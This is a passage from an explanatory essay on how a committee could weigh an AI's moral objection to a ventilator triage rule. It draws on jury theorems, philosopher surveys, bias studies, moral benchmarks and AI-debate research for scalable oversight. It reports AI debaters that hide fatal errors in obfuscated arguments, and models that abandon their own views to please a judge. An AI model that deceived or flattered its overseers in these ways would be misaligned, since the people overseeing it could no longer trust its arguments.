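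The theorem applies only if the question has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the theorem's main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. A moral realist can accept this assumption for the ventilator rule. An expressivist would have to explain what it means for an expert to be "right 60% of the time". It might mean that the expert correctly predicts, 60% of the time, what people would accept after careful thought.

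The assumption that experts err independently is harder to defend. If nine experts are each right 60% of the time and always make the same mistakes, the panel is also right only 60% of the time. Medical ethicists do not agree that closely, but they have read many of the same papers, and a bad argument in those papers can mislead them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong.

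Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the members of many expert panels respond to the same evidence. Suppose the published arguments about triage favor the correct answer with probability 0.7, and an expert who studies them has an 80% chance of seeing which answer they favor. One expert is then right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A majority of nine sees which answer the arguments favor 98% of the time, so it is right 69% of the time. A panel of a thousand would be right only 70% of the time, because the arguments favor the wrong answer in the other 30% of cases.

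In those cases each expert is right only 20% of the time, and a majority of nine only 2%. This is one way to understand the tension Dietrich and Spiekermann see between independence and competence. The experts' errors are independent only if we hold their shared influences fixed, and when a shared influence is misleading, the experts are no longer competent. The AI has probably learned from the same literature, so its agreement with the panel is weaker evidence than agreement from an additional independent expert.

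### How philosophers divide

The committee also needs a reason to think that experts are right 60% of the time rather than 40%. It can look at how much they agree. In late 2020, 1,785 professional philosophers, 23% of those invited, completed a survey of 50 to 100 questions. They could accept or lean toward more than one answer.

On the theory of right and wrong, 37% of respondents favored virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Another 32% favored deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good, and 31% favored consequentialism, on which only outcomes matter. Respondents agreed more about some practical questions. For instance, 82% thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances. In the trolley problem, 63% would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. If the only way to save the five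 were to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, 56% would not push him and 22% would. Eating meat was permissible according to 48%, while 27% accepted only vegetarian food and 18% only vegan food.

These splits limit how reliable philosophers can be on average. If exactly one of the three views about diet is correct, at most about 48% of the respondents hold it. The limit can be higher on a two-way question, but the split does not show which side is right. We should expect a split of about 60–40 whether philosophers are right 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The philosophers who ran the survey declined to treat its results as a guide to the truth, because they thought it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

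### Order and framing

Another test is whether experts' judgments change for reasons irrelevant to the question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. Some pairs tested whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, which is one way to distinguish pushing the man from turning the trolley. Others compared acts with omissions, or equally careless people whose actions had different outcomes by luck. The order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, so they may have adjusted their principles to fit judgments that depended partly on the order.

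Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, added a test of framing based on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people, and officials can choose a certain outcome or a gamble. In the original experiment, 72% of people chose the certain outcome when the description said it would save 200 people, but only 22% did when it said 400 would die, though the outcome is the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less prone to framing and order effects than other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they knew the trolley problem, had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

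Defenders of philosophical expertise reply that philosophers may still have better intuitions overall. Kevin Tobia and colleagues point out that for this to be true, philosophers' intuitions must not only differ from other people's but also be less likely to respond to irrelevant factors. They tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Philosophers' intuitions sometimes differed from other people's but did not appear more reliable.

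Later evidence is slightly more favorable. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases, in a study covered by Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. The ethicists showed some of these biases but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. In an experiment on language, described in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, philosophers were better than psychology students at ignoring irrelevant associations of words, but just as prone to a related bias that this skill should have prevented.

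None of this shows that ethicists are usually wrong. The effects matter to a panel mainly because they can push all its members in the same direction. If nine experts read the same briefing, which opens with the number of lives the ventilator rule would save, their errors may be correlated even if they have never met.

### The credentials problem

The committee may be unable to avoid unreliable experts by choosing better ones. In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that people who lack moral expertise cannot identify those who have it, because they would already need to know the moral answers to judge the candidates. He called this the credentials problem. Sarah McGrath also stresses that ethics lacks the independent check available for forecasts. She concludes that many controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge, and if she is right, this applies to the committee's beliefs as much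 as to the AI's. Proposals to build artificial moral experts face the same difficulty and, as *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out, assume that moral expertise is possible.

One reply is that the committee can reject candidates who misread the life tables, make errors in logic or approve of slavery. This would remove some bad experts, but nearly everyone on either side of the dispute about the rule would pass. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that it would be surprising if moral philosophers were no better than other people at thinking about moral problems, since they have practice in spotting bad inferences, understand moral concepts and can spend all day on such problems. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some advantage, but they do not show how large it is, and a philosopher can use the same skills to defend a mistaken starting point.

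It may also be easier to recognize a good answer than to find one. Many students can follow a proof they could never have discovered, and perhaps the committee could recognize moral expertise in the same way, by listening to candidates' reasons. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) provides some relevant evidence. The study collected responses from university philosophers, laypeople and six AI models to 12 everyday moral dilemmas that mixed important details with irrelevant ones. Then 586 members of the public compared pairs of responses on five aspects of moral reasoning, such as picking out what matters and reaching a clear conclusion. The philosophers did not do significantly better than the laypeople on any of them.

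The researchers had chosen the best response from each group for each dilemma. They had about five lay responses to choose from and three from philosophers, which may have helped the laypeople a little. The philosophers may have been no better than laypeople at this task, or they may have been better in ways that the public could not see, as the credentials problem would lead us to expect. We cannot tell which from a study that measures quality by lay readers' judgments.

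### An AI against a human ethicist

The same difficulty affects studies that compare an AI's moral advice with an expert's. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o above that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, on measures including trustworthiness and correctness. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data and that the raters had no special knowledge of ethics.

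Their own 2023 pilot study tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas published after its release. To keep the styles similar, they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. The raters, who did not know which advice came from the AI, included 17 academics and clergy, along with business students and laypeople. They scored single pieces of advice from 1 to 7 for usefulness, and GPT-4 and Appiah did about equally well. When they chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

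A reader can find two pieces of advice equally useful even though they recommend opposite things, so ratings of how useful advice seems are only weak evidence about which recommendation is right. The ratings also depend on style and on what people believe about the source. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of humans. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to the model's language. It also notes that the human answers came from undergraduates and that the test used only ten pairs of answers.

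Labeling advice as AI-written can make people less likely to prefer it. When Meincke and colleagues described a dilemma but showed no advice, 72.6% of participants preferred to hear from a human expert. When participants saw advice from both the human and the AI, 53.2% preferred the human's if the advice was correctly labeled, and 46.3% if it was unlabeled. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) similarly found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed came from an AI, regardless of who wrote them.

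Even strong approval may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a real donation with an AI or another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions. The study measured persuasion through these judgments and the donations, neither of which shows whether the advice was good.

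### Criteria written by philosophers

Some researchers judge answers by experts' standards instead of readers' impressions. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, has 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about them. The team recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria, such as whether an answer considers everyone affected, and another reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for a critical strength. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets.

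Chiu and colleagues wanted the benchmark not to favor one side of a dilemma, so they tested it. For 30 dilemmas, some experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion and others did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. This is good for a test of reasoning, but it means a high score, like a high rating for a critique, does little to show that a conclusion is right.

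In the original tests, models avoided harmful advice much more often than they weighed competing considerations well. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark scored the models too low. Under its instructions, each criterion should describe something most good answers would include, but by their count 44% of the criteria were too specific, often because they combined several requirements. After they rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the 13. Their scores rose by 19.6 and 17.3 points, close to the average gain of 18.4, so the rewrites do not seem to have favored these two over the others. They may still have made the criteria easier for AI models in general.

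Zhu and Lazar also gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. The lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 84% and 89% of what the philosophers' lists contained, and added many considerations that the philosophers had left out. But much smaller models did nearly as well on the rewritten benchmark, where Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. With scores this close, the test probably shows that both models can list relevant considerations, but it is weaker evidence of how well they weigh them. The experts in Chiu and colleagues' study averaged 0.53 and 0.55, but these scores do not show how a philosopher would compare with the models on the rewritten criteria, because the experts' reasoning was scored on the original criteria and they wrote only about 500 words per dilemma.

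The committee would find criteria like these most useful for spotting omissions. They could show that the AI never considered the patients who would lose a ventilator if the hospital dropped the rule, but the committee would still have to judge for itself whether those patients' interests outweigh the wrong that the AI describes.

Most other tests grade conclusions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 studies of moral competence in language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the views of experts or online workers, and only 10 assessed whether a judgment was reasonable. They think researchers should assess this more often, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. MedEthEx, an early system described in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, shows a problem that can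 arise when they don't. It learned from the verdicts of a single medical ethicist and could not learn from two who disagreed, so at best it could predict what its trainer would say.

### A panel for the ventilator rule

Before recruiting anyone, the committee should decide whether the panel will examine arguments or vote. A panel that examines arguments should include roughly equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the rule. But if such a panel votes, the result will mostly reflect whom the committee invited. For a vote, the committee should choose the relevant groups without considering their opinions of the rule, then pick members from each group at random.

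These groups could include intensive-care doctors, medical ethicists from different traditions, health economists, and disabled people with experience of hospital care. People with different training are less likely to share the same mistake. Disabled members may know about effects of the rule that the others would miss. They have a personal stake in the result, but so does anyone who might one day need a ventilator.

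The members should vote privately before they discuss the case, because discussion makes their votes depend on each other. They should vote again afterward, because discussion can also expose errors. About half of them could read the case for the rule first, and the rest the case against it. A large difference between the two groups' votes would suggest an order effect, although with nine people it could easily be due to chance. The members also should not be told that the objection came from an AI.

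The committee should ask panel members about each premise of the argument as well as the conclusion. Suppose the AI argues that the rule gives disabled patients lower priority because of their disability, and that doing so wrongs them. Three members accept both premises, three accept only the first and three accept only the second. Each premise then has a six-to-three majority, but only three members accept the conclusion, which needs both. The AI's argument would therefore pass if the committee counted votes on the premises but fail if it counted votes on the conclusion. Asking about each premise also identifies members who reject a factual one and may just need to see the hospital's data.

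Suppose the committee starts with its credence of 0.4 that the AI is right. If each member is right 60% of the time and they err independently, every vote for the correction has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every vote against it cancels one vote in favor. A 7–2 vote therefore has a ratio of 1.5^5, about 7.6. The middle column of the table shows the resulting credences. The last column shows the credences if the committee thinks there is a one-in-four chance that members are right only 40% of the time on questions like this.

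| Votes for and against the correction | Credence if members are 60% reliable | Credence with a one-in-four chance that they are 40% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 6–3 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 7–2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 9–0 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Under the assumptions of the last column, no vote could raise the committee's credence above two thirds, however large the panel, because a landslide might come from experts who are reliably wrong. If the committee thought 40% and 60% equally likely, even a unanimous vote would leave its credence at 0.4. The credentials problem therefore limits what the committee can learn from a vote.

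A unanimous vote can also be weaker evidence than a divided one. Suppose each of nine members is right 60% of the time, but there is a 50% chance that they all followed one influence, such as a famous paper, that is also right 60% of the time. A 9–0 vote then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, because a shared influence is a far more likely explanation than nine independent judgments that agree. A 7–2 vote has a ratio of about 7.6, because members who all followed the same influence would not have split. Real influences are rarely this strong, but the committee should ask members for their reasons and give less weight to nine votes that rest on the same reason.

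The committee could also ask, in the spirit of Snoswell and colleagues, whether a reasonable person could accept the correction. All nine members might say yes while splitting 5–4 on whether it is true. The committee would then have good grounds to keep discussing the correction, but very little reason to change its credence.

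## Debate between AI systems

Panel members can judge only the arguments they know about. In a debate, two AI systems look for arguments by defending opposing answers and trying to expose the flaws in each other's case. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer to accept. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

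### How a dispute narrows

Both systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. That system wins and the other loses. The original rules let both systems give the same answer, but most experiments assign them opposite answers.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a person should go on vacation, with that person as the judge. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no reply. The debate leaves out many other arguments, such as those about the beaches or the price of the flight. But if the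 debaters are strong, each makes the point most likely to win, so the arguments they choose are evidence about the ones they leave out.

Debate lets people settle questions they could never answer alone. Suppose Alice claims there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge can test whether one number is prime but cannot count them all. Bob asks Alice to split her total between the two halves of the range. Because the total is false, at least one of her two counts must be false too, and Bob picks that half for her to divide again. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests it. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

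Because real debaters are imperfect, the method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their small test, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing them. They also tried informal debates about photographs that only the debaters could see. A lie had to fit everything else in the photograph. A debater who called a cat a dog might have to explain away a green eye as a blade of grass, and the opponent could then ask why there was no green just above or below it.

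### The ventilator dispute as a debate

Suppose Alice defends the AI's correction of the ventilator rule and Bob defends the rule. Bob says that the rule never mentions disability and counts only expected years of life. Alice answers that some disabilities shorten life and so move patients down the list. The judge checks the hospital's life tables and finds that she is right. Bob accepts this, but points out that the rule treats a patient with heart disease the same way if their life expectancy is the same. The judge can check that too, and it is true.

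Alice then argues that equal treatment can still be unfair to patients who lose years of life to a disability and then lose the bed because of it. Bob replies that if the bed goes to someone with five years left, someone else may lose thirty. The dispute now depends on whether a patient with five years left has as strong a claim to the bed as a patient with thirty.

In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving explained that the judge follows the argument until it reaches a "ground fact" that the judge can check. In the vacation debate, the judge can check that fact with the passport office. The ventilator debate ends at an intuition, which the judge cannot look up, and the committee's members probably disagreed about the rule because their intuitions differed.

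The debate has still helped by clearing up two factual points and leaving the judge to compare two patients instead of assessing a whole policy. But the debaters influence which two patients the judge compares. Alice would like the debate to end with patients who have 25 and 30 years ahead, since a five-year difference may seem a poor reason to let one of them die. Bob would prefer patients with six months and 50 years. The rule covers both pairs, and a judge could easily agree with Alice about hers and with Bob about his. People weigh an intuition against others, so one is rarely enough to refute a moral rule, whereas one false count is enough to refute Alice's total in the debate about primes. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debate follows only one line of evidence. They say that debaters can combine several lines if the considerations can simply be added together, but that this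 may not work in general.

"AI safety via debate" acknowledges that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions: "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If one debater opens with a false claim that the judge already believes, the other may have no argument that the judge will accept.

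A debater could also argue that the question has no clear answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. In the ventilator case, admitting ignorance might well be the most honest position, but if that position always won, the committee would learn nothing from debate.

### Obfuscated arguments

The debate about primes works only if Bob knows which half of Alice's count is false. Suppose he is sure that her total is wrong but cannot count either half himself. If only one half is false in each of 20 rounds and he has to guess which, he will reach a false number about once in a million debates.

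*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a problem found in tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not show the judge where the argument went wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

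Philosophy may be especially vulnerable to long arguments whose errors are hard to locate. An argument against the ventilator rule might have 40 steps, each 98% likely to be true. If the argument needs every step and the errors are independent, the chance that it establishes its conclusion is only 0.98^40, or about 45%. Yet a judge who checks any one step will almost always find it sound. Bob can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a prejudiced committee member could say the same about a good argument whose conclusion they disliked.

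Theorists have solved part of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more, but the rules work only for a limited class of problems. A 2025 design by the same researchers covers a wider class, but its guarantees hold only on average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure that covers this wider class and works for each individual question.

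In one of their examples, Alice claims that most published papers on a subject support some statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 support it. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and disputes it. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim, and with ten picks he has about a 94% chance of picking at least one false claim.

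Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false claim would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Alice therefore has to use arguments that would survive a few mistakes, and Bob can find a lie in those by sampling.

The saving grows when each claim depends on further claims. If each claim depends on 99 others, there are 99³, or 970,299, claims three levels down. If the one-in-four chance applies at every level, one run of the debate has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 runs catch it 95% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. They also prove that no rules can do fundamentally better if they treat human judgment as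 a black box that returns answers.

A similar limit could help in moral debates. If an argument depends on all of its premises, an error in any one of them overturns it, so its sensitivity equals the number of premises. With a limit of ten, the 40-step argument would lose, while an argument with two premises (that the rule lowers disabled patients' priority, and that this wrongs them) would pass. However, the limit could also make Alice lose when the correction is right. If eleven equally weighty considerations support the correction and ten oppose it, an error in any one of the eleven would remove the majority, so the sensitivity is eleven. Alice would then lose unless she could find a less sensitive argument for the correction.

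The theory also treats the judge's verdict on the final claim as correct. A debate therefore shows what the judge's small judgments imply. If those judgments reflect a prejudice against disabled people, two honest debaters can still lead the judge to a prejudiced conclusion.

### Experiments with an answer key

Early experiments asked judges questions about short stories that they could not read, or could read only briefly. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, did find an improvement, using longer debates in which judges could question the debaters but could not read any of the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the models to win also made judges more accurate. In such experiments, the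 debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used questions on which people already had strong opinions. In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical, judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer and the judge questioned it.

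Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among skeptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance. The published percentages also let readers calculate how often people changed their minds in each direction.

| | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
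| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 3.0 |
| Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 1.5 |

Debate corrected no more of people's errors than consultancy did. Its advantage was that it misled fewer of the people who had been right.

The ratios in the last column are likelihood ratios. Suppose a committee member rejects the AI's correction at first but then changes her mind. If she has heard a debate, the ratio is 3.0, and her change of mind should raise the committee's credence in the correction from 0.4 to about 0.66. If she has heard only the AI's own case, the ratio is 1.5, and the credence should rise to about 0.5. An AI that corrects its principal and then answers questions is acting as a consultant, so the lower ratio is more relevant. Both ratios were measured on factual claims, and nobody has measured them on moral ones.

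Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which people heard only one side. A person who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy result.

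*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger experiment in October, with 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the topic, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

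Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate, because people who start below 50% on a two-way question will move toward 50% if they simply guess again. The final scores of the two groups differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance with roughly a hundred people in each condition.

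Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they gave more weight to confident people, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. In another group, discussion among participants did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they discussed it. This supports asking panel members to vote privately after a debate, at least on factual questions.

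Debate was less useful to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that may have been chance. Voting did not reliably help AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion helped only when the seven judges were different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. A hospital that used several copies of one AI as its jury would risk reinforcing the mistakes those copies share.

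Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already. If this is right, debate may help less in the ventilator dispute, where the members already know most of the facts and disagree about what follows from them.

### An experiment without an answer key

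An earlier experiment by the same group is the closest to the committee's problem. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, noticed that earlier studies had treated defending a wrong answer as lying. But a debater isn't lying if it believes the wrong answer, and it may defend that answer as well as an opponent defends the right one. They therefore chose questions without an answer key and measured what the debaters believed.

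Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The other 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models answered each question five times: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief, then reworded the question to see whether the answer stayed the same. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

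Before a debate, researchers told a model that its goal was to persuade a judge, gave it a description of the judge written to conflict with the model's own belief, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would be told that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. All four models abandoned their own view much more often with such a description than without one (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini did so more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, and the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate.

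The models' task was to win, so choosing the judge's side was a sensible strategy and does not prove that they would flatter a user who wanted the truth. But it does limit what a committee can learn from the side an AI chooses to defend. Suppose a committee opposes a set of corrections, and an AI privately agrees with 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones but takes the committee's side in 70% of the cases where they disagree. The AI will openly support 24% of the right corrections and 12% of the wrong ones, so its support still has a likelihood ratio of 2. When it sides with the committee, the ratio is 76/88, or about 0.86, compared with 20/60, or about 0.33, for an AI that always defends the side it agrees with. The committee should therefore learn very little from this AI's agreement. The committee can test for the problem by asking the AI to choose a side twice, once after saying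 that the judges favor the rule and once after saying that they oppose it.

In the debates themselves, each side had three turns of about 200 words. The judge was always a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had instructions to be objective and did not play the character that the debaters had heard about. The four models all debated each other. Carro and colleagues summarized the results in Elo ratings, which chess players also use. Under this system, the chance that a debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ is

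1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

When both debaters wrote at the same time, o3 had a rating of 110.7, Claude 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. These ratings give o3 about a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and it won 80% of their debates. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings.

Every model had a higher rating when it argued for its own belief than when it argued against it. Consultants also persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

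Another possible explanation is the judge's own prior beliefs, which Carro and colleagues suspect played a large part but did not measure. The judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of simultaneous debates and 85.9% of sequential ones, whichever models were arguing. If the judge, Haiku, shared the other models' moral views, a debater that argued for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's. Some positions are also easier for anyone to defend. For example, one question was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go, and a model that argues against the bribe has the better case as well as the advantage of sincerity. Carro and colleagues had the models switch sides, which made the contest between models fairer but could not separate the effect of a model's belief from the strength of the position it believed in.

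Carro and colleagues also gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 more often rated the argument against the model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). These arguments were also slightly more aggressive. Carro and colleagues suggest that, as in people, defending something one doesn't believe may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. An unpopular position may also simply need more evidence and examples. The arguments that won debates differed from those that looked best side by side, so a well-made argument for the correction is poor evidence that the AI believes it.

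The 145 questions were probably easier than the ventilator dispute, because the selection removed every question that a model answered inconsistently. The study also used no human judges, and its debaters were only somewhat more capable than the judge. Above all, the study could not measure accuracy. It shows what persuades one AI judge, and a debater can persuade a judge of a false moral claim as well as a true one.

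### Whether the results carry over to values

In factual debates, the debaters can give the judge new information, and false claims tend to conflict with other facts. Moral debates often lack both advantages. Someone can believe that length of life is a fair basis for giving out ventilators without making a false factual claim or contradicting themselves, so the other side may have nothing to expose.

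The results should apply best to the factual parts of a moral dispute. In the ventilator debate, Alice caught Bob's misleading suggestion that the rule could not affect disabled patients, and the experiments give some reason to expect real debaters to catch such claims. An AI that presented the correction without an opponent might also leave out what other patients could lose under the rule, which an opponent would have every reason to mention.

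Researchers can also test debate on moral questions that have a widely accepted answer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving suggested using two résumés that are identical except for the name, which sounds white on one and Black on the other. The name should make no difference to the judge's verdict, so if a debater can use it to make one candidate look worse, debate has failed. He also suggested finding two experts who agree on a question, tossing a coin to decide which of them must argue for the opposite answer, and seeing who wins. The committee could adapt the résumé test by using two patients who differ only in a disability that does not affect their life expectancy. Passing such tests would show that debate resists some known prejudices, but the committee would still not know whether debate gives the right answer when informed people disagree.

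Defenders of debate can reply that it only has to bring out what the judge would conclude after hearing both sides. In the interview, Irving described debate as a way of compressing what people would conclude if they could think about a question for a very long time. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), he and Amanda Askell apply this standard to a person's values, much as some philosophers define moral truth by what people would accept on reflection. On this view, the ventilator debate is not flawed for ending at an intuition, because the debate is meant to find the judge's considered values.

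The reply at least turns debate into a prediction that the committee can partly check, though it leaves open whether such a conclusion would settle the matter. Irving and colleagues propose asking judges for their view after each statement. If the last few statements still change it, the debate has stopped too early. The verdict also should not depend on who spoke last, as it often did in the 2025 experiment. But a judge who ignored the debate would pass both tests. Haiku's verdicts were very stable, perhaps because the arguments so rarely changed its answer.

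None of these experiments followed judges for as long as a month. A better test would compare a short debate with longer reflection. The committee could have some people judge the ventilator debate in an hour, then give them a month to read, talk to disabled patients and doctors, and hear new arguments. If most of them still held the view they had formed after the debate, the debate would have predicted their considered judgment well. The committee would also need a comparison group that heard only the AI's case, because people may stick to their first answer out of stubbornness.

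Even a good prediction would apply only to particular judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that debate may help people who are willing to correct their biases but let debaters exploit the biases of people who aren't. The committee could therefore hold the debate before a varied panel, then repeat it with the debaters' sides and speaking order swapped. It should also ask the judges for their views beforehand and keep these from the debaters, who might otherwise argue for whatever the judges already believe. If judges who initially favored the rule accepted the correction in both versions, the committee would have better evidence than the AI could provide by arguing alone.

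## Consistency checks

In a debate, an opponent has to find the flaw in the AI's case, but the committee can also look for flaws itself by asking the AI several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this method for AIs that outperform people and whose answers no person can grade. If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a person can see the contradiction without knowing which one that is.

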